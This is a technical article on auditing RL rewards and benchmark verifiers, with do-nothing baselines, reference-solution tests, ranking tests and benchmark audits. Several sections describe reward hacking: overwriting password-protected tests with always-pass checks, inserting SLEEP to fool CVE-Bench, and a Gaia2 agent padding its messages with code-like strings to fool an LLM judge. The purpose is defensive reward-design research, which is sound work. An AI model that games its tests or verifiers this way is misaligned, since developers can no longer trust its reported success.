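SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on a file system that the agent could modify. Listing or overwriting the files in such an archive doesn't require the password, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without solving a task. Testing with an agent that does nothing would not have revealed this flaw. One fixed script could exploit it on every job, which makes the script a trivial policy of a kind, but finding such tricks usually takes a deliberate search for exploits.

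Zhu and colleagues also used their checks to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The verifier checked only for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query. This had inflated results by 32.5%. Agents passed another test so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach the test's target server directly.

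### The current versions

Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, has since released two successors. Its announcement of the latest, *𝜏³-Bench*, lists corrections, many from outside audits, to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026) ran its experiments on a release of the second version and counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks in that release. The corrections deal with wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions. Sierra gives no score for a do-nothing agent.

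The basic rule is still in use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the second version's reward unchanged for 50 airline cases and describes it as the product of two conditions: the database must match exactly, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. An agent that does nothing still meets both conditions if the task requires no change and no facts.

Empty replies now cause a different problem. In *J-tau*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that the scoring code treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors. It retries them up to three times and then leaves the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted such attempts as failures, it scored 28.7%. Larger models' scores changed much less.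 For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3% under the original rule and 87.3% under the corrected one.

Under the original rule, an agent that never replied would have no attempts left to average. A developer who tests only an empty reply could therefore see an error or a blank and assume the old flaw is gone. A fixed polite refusal is a better test because it would count as a real reply and leave the database unchanged.

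Users of the original airline tasks have another reason to rerun the check. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for that set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and the leaderboard now offers a cleaned set of the other 26. It removed tasks for reasons such as wrong answer keys, contradictory rules and impossible dates, regardless of whether a policy that does nothing would pass them. The do-nothing score on the remaining tasks could therefore be higher or lower than 38%.

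The SWE-Lancer result applies to the version that Zhu and colleagues examined, and they warn that later revisions of any of the ten benchmarks may behave differently. Anyone who plans to use SWE-Lancer as a reward should try overwriting the tests in their own copy.

### When doing nothing is right

Deleting the tasks that a silent agent passes would teach an airline agent to grant every request, even though it has to refuse some refunds. But with the original mix of tasks, a policy that always acts would have to succeed on 61% of the 31 tasks that call for a change to match a policy that never acts.

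The simplest fix is to score the two kinds of task separately. The silent agent then gets 100% on the 19 tasks that call for no change and 0% on the other 31, which distinguishes it from a mediocre agent that actually attempts the tasks. The smaller groups make each score noisier, since one task out of 19 is worth more than five percentage points. Separate scores also don't change the reward itself, so a careful refusal and an empty reply still receive the same amount.

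Requiring a stated reason does change the reward. The code could use tau-bench's existing rule about required facts to check that the agent tells the customer the ticket is non-refundable. This makes verification harder. A text match rejects a correct refusal that says "we can't return your money", and it accepts a message that lists every rule in the airline's policy. A judge model handles paraphrases better but makes errors of its own. This version of the reward should be tested with a new trivial policy that refuses every request and always cites the most common reason. If that reason is correct for eight of the 50 tasks, the floor is 16%.

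Developers could also require evidence of work, such as looking up the booking before refusing. A policy that does nothing would then no longer pass, but a policy can learn to make the lookup and ignore the result.

Balancing the set requires more tasks in which the agent should act. To lower the silent agent's score from 38% to 10% without dropping any refusals, the developers of the airline tasks would have to write 140 new ones. They could instead write 19, pairing each refusal with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant, for instance because the ticket is now refundable, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. A policy that always refuses or always grants would then score zero. Rewards would become rarer, though, because a policy with an independent 10% chance of getting each half right gets both right only 1% of the time. Balancing also changes how often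 refusal is correct, so a policy trained on an even mix may refuse too often if real customers seldom ask for forbidden refunds.

For evaluation, separate scores are probably enough. For training, pairs are the best of these options if the starting policy succeeds often enough to earn any reward, because only pairs remove the reward for silence without a more complicated verifier.

### Copying the opening of an article

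Trivial policies can also test a reward based on human judgments. In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues included a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each text. They compared it with other summaries on 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. Three labelers judged each pair of summaries under the instructions used for training, and the majority decided.

| Copied opening compared with | Reddit posts: copy preferred | News articles: copy preferred |
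|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Model trained on 60,000 human labels | 55% | 60% |

If labelers had no preference, each figure would be close to 50%. A baseline that does no summarizing should lose to a human-written summary and so score below 50%, but copying scored far higher. Labelers also preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries, 96% and 84% of the time, but after 60,000 labels the model was still slightly less popular than the simple copying script.

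The opening of a news story is a strong baseline because reporters put the main facts first. Copying also keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each collection and found that 26 and 29 made only claims the source supported. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to the reference summaries, and the researchers concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. Checking for copied sentences is quick, so labelers who mainly did that could work faster.

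Scoring this baseline before training would probably have revealed labelers' preference for copying. This is an inference, since the published comparisons used the finished models and labelers who had already worked on the project. Labeling quality also varied over time, so an early test might have given a weaker result. But the test would have needed few texts. If labelers had no preference, copying would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons only 2% of the time. At the preference rates in the table, it would win on average about 19 of 20 on Reddit posts and 18 of 20 on news.

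The same test works on the reward model once it exists. If a copied opening scored +2 on the 2019 code's rescaled scores, it would be two standard deviations above the starting model's average. A developer who saw that score would have good reason to expect training to produce a policy that copies.

### How many trials are enough

When a trivial policy never passes, its true pass rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no passes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

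p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. The upper limit on the pass rate is about 6% after 50 trials without a pass and 1% after 300. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

Even a low pass rate matters because training makes many attempts. The summarization runs used two million. If all of those attempts produced a trivial output with a 0.1% pass rate, that output would earn reward 2,000 times. GRPO also assigns a large advantage to a success that is rare within its group.

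The bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks that training will use. If the developer runs a silent agent on every training task and the verifier is deterministic, the result is exact for those tasks, and repeating the run would give the same result. The bound then applies only to new tasks from the same source. Near-duplicate tasks don't count as separate trials. If a program generated 300 tasks from ten templates, and tasks from the same template always pass or fail together, the developer has only ten trials. If none of them pass, the upper bound on the pass rate is 26%.

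## Scoring work known to be correct

To check that correct work earns full reward, a developer runs each task's reference solution through the complete reward code, in the environment where training will run. If the maximum is 1.1, including 0.1 for putting the answer in a box, and the reference solution earns only 1.0, the code probably failed to detect the box. The code must also give the maximum to correct answers in other forms, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2, or a working program written very differently from the reference.

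### What a false negative does to training

Suppose the policy answers the marble question eight times and gets it right four times, writing 0.5 three times and 1/2 once. A correct verifier would give all four right answers an advantage of +1. A verifier that accepts only 1/2 gives the three 0.5 answers a negative advantage, so the update makes three valid solutions, including their reasoning, less likely.

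On a harder problem, the policy might be right only once in eight attempts. If the verifier rejects that correct answer, the policy learns nothing from the group, and the reward log looks the same as it would for a problem the policy can't solve. False negatives can be most common where correct answers are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

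In another study from their survey, 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. Fixing such verdicts raised the trained model's score modestly, from 51.8 to 54.5. The harm is greater when the checker rejects a whole category of answers, because the model can stop improving on that category. Checkers also transfer badly between subjects. Rule-based checkers that accept about 90% of correct mathematics answers accept only 35% to 58% of correct general science answers.

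### A correct fraction that scores zero

Suppose the answer key for the marble question contains 1/2, and a response ends with `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the usual way to typeset that fraction. The reward code finds the answer with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text:

`\\boxed\{(.*?)\}`

The pattern captures everything between the box's opening brace and the first closing brace, which ends the numerator, so the code extracts `\frac{1`. The comparison function can convert 1/2 and 0.5 to the same number, but it can't parse this fragment, so it returns zero.

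| Final answer | Extracted text | Reward | Reward it should earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{1/2}` | `1/2` | 1 | 1 |
| `\boxed{0.5}` | `0.5` | 1 | 1 |
| `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | `\frac{1` | 0 | 1 |
| `\boxed{\frac{2}{3}}` | `\frac{2` | 0 | 0 |

The fault appears only when the developer tests the correct answer written in a different form. The code gives full reward to the reference as it appears in the key, and it rejects the wrong answer `\frac{2}{3}`, though for the wrong reason.

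Deleting the question mark makes the pattern run to the last closing brace on the line. That fixes this response but breaks any response with more braces after the box. A reliable extractor adds one to a count for each opening brace, subtracts one for each closing brace, and stops when the count returns to zero. In this box the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

Whole-number answers have no inner braces, so a training set made up mostly of whole numbers would still produce a healthy average reward. On fractions, the policy would learn to write a slash. This would be harmless in itself, but the update would also penalize good solutions that used the other notation. And on problems where the policy always writes braces, as it might for √3/2, every correct answer would score zero. (Accepting more formats can also let more wrong answers through, so a repaired extractor needs tests on malformed text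 too.)

### Running, rewriting and damaging the reference

The full procedure starts by repeatedly running the unchanged reference with the same container, time limit, memory and network access as training. A reference that passed for the benchmark's developers may fail elsewhere. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, dropped one of the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its reference did not pass in the study's setup.

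Scoring the same correct program repeatedly exposes unstable tests, which pass or fail it at random. If a test fails a correct program 10% of the time, five independent runs have a 41% chance of showing a failure, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. In GRPO, such a test damages training by penalizing correct answers. In a group of eight correct answers, at least one fails 57% of the time. If exactly one fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65.

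Next, the developer rewrites the reference in ways that keep it correct, then introduces errors. Only the errors should change the verdict.

| Kind of task | Changes that should keep full reward | Changes that should lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Write 1/2 as 0.5 or as a typeset fraction | Flip the sign, change a digit |
| Programming | Rename internal functions, use another algorithm | Return a constant, leave out a required case |
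| Using apps | Add lookups, reorder independent actions | Choose the wrong recipient, omit an action |
| Numerical output | Change the number of trailing zeros | Scale the values, add noise, insert missing values |

A person has to confirm the label on each change, because what counts as correct depends on the task's wording. If the question asks for a fraction, 0.5 may be wrong. In code, a small edit meant to break a program sometimes leaves its behavior unchanged, in which case the verifier should accept it.

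The errors introduced into correct answers should also vary in size relative to the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Changing 12,000 to 12,001 would reveal this fault, but changing 12 to 13 would not.

Rajan tested the verifiers of 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters. A program damaged the reference outputs by scaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows and similar changes, then ran the 780 resulting wrong outputs through the tasks' own verifiers. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the program replaced the locations of the optima with NaN ("not a number").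 Attacks by language models had not broken any of these five tasks. Rajan could not settle one case without a specialist. A verifier accepted a map whose values were 1.34 times too large, and deciding whether that was an error required knowing how far the scientific method may underestimate.

A reference taken from the answer key can't reveal an error in the key, because a wrong key always matches itself, so the developer needs a solution from an independent source. Finding one is worth the effort, as Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

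### Gaia2's altered reference actions

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used altered references to test a verifier that served as both a benchmark and a training reward. Gaia2's agents work on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages, calendars and cabs. For each scenario, a person wrote a reference, the shortest sequence of actions that changes the phone's data as the user asked.

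The verifier first checks that the agent called each data-changing tool as many times as the reference did. Lookups don't count, so the agent can make any number of them. The verifier then pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Fields such as an email's ID must match exactly, and a language model judges free text such as the body of a message. If one action depends on another, they must happen in the right order. For timed actions, the agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

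To test the verifier, the researchers changed the reference actions in ways they knew would either preserve or destroy correctness. They ran the original and altered sequences through the verifier and checked that each verdict was the expected one. Under the verifier's rules, for example, a sequence with an extra calendar lookup should pass, and one that sends a timed message 40 seconds late should fail.

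These tests are quick to rerun, but Froger and colleagues warn that the tests catch only anticipated behavior and that altered references may not resemble what agents do. They therefore also labeled 450 attempts by real agents as successes or failures. In the results table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that were successful, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted.

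| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier, with Llama 3.3 70B judging text | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone, given all the criteria | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Judging by the figures, about 150 of the 450 attempts succeeded. Gaia2's verifier with Llama rejected seven or eight of the successes and accepted one or two failures, while Llama alone accepted roughly 100 failures. Replacing Llama with another judge raised the false-negative rate from 5% to 11%, probably because the researchers had adjusted the prompts for Llama. A team that changes its judge model should therefore repeat these tests.

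Training exposed a fault in the first version of the verifier. In search scenarios, the agent's only data-changing action is its final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the language model's judgment of that message. The agent learned to fill the message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. When asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user, it sent a mass of nested template commands that named nobody, and the language model accepted it. The researchers added a general check on message style, which stopped this exploit and prevented others in follow-up experiments.

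Froger and colleagues don't say whether the altered-reference tests existed before the exploit appeared, so it isn't clear that those tests missed it. But small changes to a correct message are unlikely to produce anything like the exploit. The 450 labeled attempts were also a poor sample of what a policy might write after training against the judge, because they came from agents running the benchmark.

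The verifier can also reject valid work, because it accepts only one set of data-changing actions for each task. If the reference sends a message in the Chats app, an agent that uses the Messages app fails. The benchmark relies on task descriptions clear enough to rule out the alternative. A developer can test a description by switching the app in the reference and asking a person whether the description rules out the switched version.

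### OpenAI's audits of programming benchmarks

In programming tasks, the reference solution can pass every time even when the tests reject most other correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a bug report and the change that fixed it. That change is the reference solution, and programmers wrote the tests alongside it, so it nearly always passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description never mentions that name, so an equivalent solution that gives the function another name fails. Renaming the function in the original fix would have exposed the problem without the need for a new solution.

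Another task comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so the sample was not random. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In 26, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't request. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

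The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions make models fail. If the 362 unaudited problems had no such faults, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%. The actual rate could be higher, since a model can pass an overly narrow test by remembering the original fix. The audit also gives no estimate of how many tests are too lenient, because problems with lenient tests are easier to pass, so they were less likely to be selected.

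Memory helped on some of these problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task from the Django web framework required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its reasoning. If developers used these tests as a reward, training would favor remembering the original code over solving the problem as described.

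OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 longer tasks, but withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the tasks, their tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of all 731. A separate review by engineers, five per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

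Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate describes the whole public set. It may be too low, because the closer reviews covered only the flagged tasks. It also isn't a false-negative rate, because it includes tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers gave that as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark.

### Repairs and their cost

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The final audits flagged faults in 200 tasks, and 23 paid engineers spent 404 hours reviewing every flagged fault, or about two hours per task. The engineers left 43 of those tasks unchanged, and a later review of the whole set led to changes in another 340.

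Many repairs added a requirement to the task description that the tests already enforced. In one task, models followed the instructions and reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The repaired description says to remove the ".app" ending. If a test depended on an accidental detail of the original code, the team discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

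To check a new description, a second engineer wrote a solution from it without seeing the original task or the reference. The team kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than renaming functions in the reference, because the second engineer may choose a different design. It also takes more work, since somebody has to solve the task again.

Other repairs dealt with the environment. On 253 tasks, the verifier had tested an entire software project when it needed to test only part of it, which could exhaust the memory or the time limit. In one task, altered line endings in a test file made even the reference fail. In the finished set, the reference passes all 642 tasks and an empty submission fails all of them. Rajan attacked a sample of the repaired tasks and found that some tests still accept wrong patches.

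Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work on a computer's command line, needed similar repairs. Its developers had reviewed and attacked version 2.0 before release, but Terminal-Bench (2026) lists fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. At least nine had broken because outside software or web content changed after release. A reference that passed last month may therefore fail today, so developers should rerun all references shortly before training.

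Eight tasks gave at least one valid approach too little time, memory or other resources to finish consistently. The repair rule in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generally allows at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier need, so if they take 10 minutes, the limit becomes at least 15. Even this may be too little for an agent, which has to find the solution first. On version 2.1, more than half of the attempts that failed under the default time limit ran out of time.

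The repairs raised one agent's score by 12 percentage points, and no task remained unsolved. In an earlier version of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts on the changed tasks had gone into work that version 2.1 confirms as solvable. In training, a team would have paid for those tokens, and the attempts would have received a reward of zero.

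Language models can reduce the work of repairing tests, but the tests they write need the same checks as any others. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference. Running the reference removed those. A judge model then approved many of the remaining tests as able to block the wrong patches. In the 42 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code, 16 of the approved tests accepted both the reference and the wrong patch.

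## Comparing hand-built outcomes the reward must rank correctly

To run the ranking test, a developer writes down two complete outcomes whose order nobody disputes, computes the return of each, and checks that the better one scores higher. The test is useful for tasks like driving across a city, which have no reference solution to score. Few people could say how many points a safe but late arrival deserves, but everyone agrees that it is better than a crash.

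Knox and colleagues state the condition this way, where G is the return:

A is worse than B if and only if G(A) < G(B)

A single pair of outcomes ranked in the wrong order proves that the reward has a flaw. It doesn't measure how serious the flaw is, but the flaw is probably serious if people strongly prefer the outcome that the reward ranks lower.

To build an outcome, the developer writes down the values that the reward code reads, such as the car's position, speed and damage at each time step, and runs the real code on them. This needs no trained policy and often no simulator.

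A reward can rank outcomes incorrectly even when every term has the right sign, so sign tests on single terms won't catch the error. For example, a reward for a help-desk assistant might give 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.5 for politeness, and deduct 0.3 per hundred words. It would then give 0.1 to a blunt, correct answer of 300 words but 0.35 to a polite, wrong answer of 50 words.

### Eight checks and nine driving rewards

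The ranking test is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to examine it more closely.

| Check | What the developer looks for | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to act, such as keeping to the lane's center, with no assurance that they leave the best policy unchanged | Fault |
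| 2. Preference order | Two outcomes that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way | Fault |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A break-even accident rate that people would find unacceptable | Fault |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behavior in trained policies that the reward encourages | Fault |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that don't affect the return | Warning |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | Warning |
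| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that someone tuned until training went well | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when an attempt ends | Warning |

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applied sanity checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. In one of the ten, collisions appeared to be impossible. For the other nine, it estimated the return for a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, for a car that stays parked, and for a successful trip.

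| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded streets (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Intersection with blocked views (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City, CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City, learning aided by imitation (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City, with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
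| City, with traffic lights (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

In seven of the nine, the crash scores higher than the parked car. One of the seven is a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. The first crash figure, −2,342, corrects the paper's printed value of −515.71, which leaves out the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The paper's later calculations match the corrected figure.

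Under the roundabout reward, a car at the ideal speed gets about 5 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the 10-point crash penalty in a fifth of a second. A designer can make this mistake by comparing the penalty only with the reward for a single step, next to which it looks large. The penalty would have to exceed 660 points for the reward to rank the crash below the parked car.

With the motion planner, the main problem is the parked car's score. The car loses points throughout the six-minute time limit because it isn't moving at the desired speed. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 3,000 would still leave the crash with a higher score than the parked car.

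These returns depend on assumptions about speed and, where a paper gave too little information, a trip length of 1 km. They also leave out discounting, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Nearly all the papers used discounting in training, so developers should also compute returns with their own discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a penalty of 100 that arrives after 30 seconds counts for only about 5 at the start of the drive. A reward that passes the test without discounting can therefore fail once it is included.

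Shaping was common too. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving, such as overtaking or steering straight, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues examined in detail separated these rewards from the true objective. A safe form of shaping exists. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give its formula:

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

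Here F is the extra reward for a step, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that scores states, such as progress along the route. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards for an attempt add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so a car gains nothing by driving in circles. Φ must also have the same value, normally zero, wherever an attempt can end, so that a car that crashes halfway loses all the extra reward it got for progress. The 2017 CARLA reward adds points for each meter and doesn't remove them after a crash.

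### How much risk a reward allows

Two of the nine rewards rank the crash last, but they could still favor a policy that crashes far too often. To find out how often, the developer needs three outcomes: A is a risk that ends badly, B is a safe default, and C is a risk that pays off. According to standard utility theory, there is some probability p at which a rational agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

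G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

If a policy succeeds more often than p, its average return is higher than that of the default. For driving, A is the crash halfway, B the parked car and C the successful trip. At the break-even point, each crash goes with p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip before the crash itself. For a trip of length L, this gives

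distance per crash = ( p/(1 − p) + 0.5 ) · L

Take a 10 km trip that earns 100 if it succeeds, while parking earns 0 and a crash halfway earns 50 minus a penalty.

| Crash penalty | Return of the crash | Break-even p | Distance per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | None: a certain crash scores higher than parking | None |
| 100 | −50 | 1/3 | 10 km |
| 1,000 | −950 | 0.905 | 100 km |
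| 20,000 | −19,950 | 0.995 | 2,000 km |

A penalty of 40 fails the ranking test. A penalty of 100 passes, but a car that crashes once every 10 km scores the same as one that never leaves its parking space. The car earns 10 points per kilometer, so the break-even distance between crashes, in kilometers, is the penalty divided by 10.

By the same calculation, the reward for crowded streets breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km, and the reward for the intersection at one per 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. As a rough lower bound on what society tolerates, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at about 2,000 times that crash rate, which implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash.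 The estimate is crude, but correcting it would hardly close a gap this large.

However, a large penalty can train the car not to move. Suppose an early policy crashes halfway through half its trips. With a penalty of 20,000, it averages −9,925, so training will push it toward parking. With a penalty of 100, it averages +25 and keeps driving, which gives it a chance to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty is a training aid and doesn't belong in the definition of the task. Developers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, use explicit, rigorous shaping, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it, and they list the experiment as future work. A developer who raises the penalty gradually should run the ranking and indifference tests on the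 final value and make sure training continues long enough to reach it.

Gambles can also expose a badly designed reward term when no accident is involved. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route that a ride covers. A service that always drops its passengers halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes, and most people would surely agree, so the reward should rank it higher.

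The indifference test can also help set weights, since a developer can choose an acceptable accident rate and solve for the penalty. Knox and colleagues also discuss expressing every term in money, which removes the need for separate weights. A developer could price deaths using the US Department of Transportation's official value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

### Finding a requirement the reward leaves out

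A reward can't correctly rank two outcomes that differ only in something it doesn't measure. To find such an omission, the developer takes one complete outcome, changes only one property that people care about, and recomputes the return. If the return stays the same, the reward doesn't depend on that property. For example, a ride with violent braking might get the same reward as a smooth one that covers the same route in the same time.

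An unchanged return is only a warning, because a person still has to decide whether the property matters. The developer also has to think of the property first. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects outside the car.

Facebook's negotiation agents are a simple example. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained language models to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, and the full set was worth 10 points to each. The agent's reward was the value of the items it got, or zero if the two sides failed to agree.

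That reward did not require intelligible English. An agent that ends a negotiation with two hats worth 5 points each earns 10 points, and it still earns 10 if the messages are replaced with nonsense and the deal stays the same. Anyone who expected the agents to negotiate with people could have found this omission in minutes by comparing these two outcomes.

The researchers ran into this problem when they updated both agents during reinforcement learning, and the agents' messages diverged from human language. The paper mentions this briefly to explain a change in method. The researchers froze one agent, which had learned to imitate people, and trained only the other. They also made one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The reward still did not require human-like language, so the training data had to supply that requirement. Some drift remained, as the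 trained agent predicted human messages slightly less well than before, but people could still negotiate with it.

Honesty was also missing from the reward. Some agents asked for an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. Two negotiations that end in the same deal get the same return, even if the messages were sincere in one and not in the other. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agents are for, since human negotiators bluff too.

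This test would have missed another problem. The agent trained with reinforcement learning reached a deal in 90% of its negotiations with the frozen model but only 67% of those with people, who often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. The reward already gave zero for no deal, so it ranked those outcomes correctly. The problem was that the frozen model tolerated repeated demands more than people did.

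A more dangerous omission appears in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards. In one simulated task, a care robot scratches a patient's itch. A trained policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Scoring the same scratching motion at a gentle force and at a painful one would have shown how little the reward depended on force.

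### Scoring a longer list of rankings

With more than a few outcomes, a developer may want a single number for how well the reward agrees with people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares the order that people give with the order of the returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a set of pairs:

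coefficient = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the return and the people rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only in the return, and Y is the number that tie only in the people's judgment. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose people rank a smooth trip first, a jerky trip second, parking third and a crash last, which makes six pairs. The earlier 10 km reward, with a crash penalty of 40, gives these outcomes 100, 100, 0 and 10. It ranks four pairs correctly, reverses parking and the crash, and ties the two trips, so Kendall's tau-b is 3/√(6 × 5), or 0.55. Raising the penalty to 100 corrects the reversed pair but leaves the tie, and the coefficient rises to 0.91.

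A reward can score well despite a serious fault because every pair counts equally. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and a reward that ranks 44 of them correctly scores 0.96 even if the remaining pair is a fatal crash and a parked car. Developers should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score. The method doesn't need a complete ranking, and it can compare distributions of outcomes, such as a gamble of one crash per 10 km against staying parked.

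Developers can also use rankings to screen rewards automatically. CARD, one of the methods covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps attempts from earlier training runs and checks whether each new candidate reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. This takes far less computation than training a policy on every candidate. But the stored attempts contain only the kinds of failure that earlier policies produced, so a developer can add hand-built failures that no policy has reached yet.

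Other measures compare one reward with another. One of them, EPIC, removes the effect of safe shaping from both rewards, then calculates the correlation between them. Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC could be unreliable for learned rewards because it evaluates them on impossible events, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Their version uses a model of the environment to stay close to events that can happen. These measures help only if developers already have a reward they trust, whereas people can provide rankings directly.

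No finite list of pairs can prove that a reward is safe to optimize. In the cleaning-robot example, suppose that cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the reward gives 1 for each. The robot can clean eight different sets of rooms, and a program that compares all 28 pairs of sets finds no reversal. A reversal can still appear if the robot acts at random. A policy that cleans only the kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, has a true value of 1.8 and a reward of 0.9 on average. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a true value of 1 and a reward of 1, so the reward ranks it higher even though it is worth less.

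Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Even if a reward ranks success first, training on it can make a failure more common when the starting policy already produces that failure often.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

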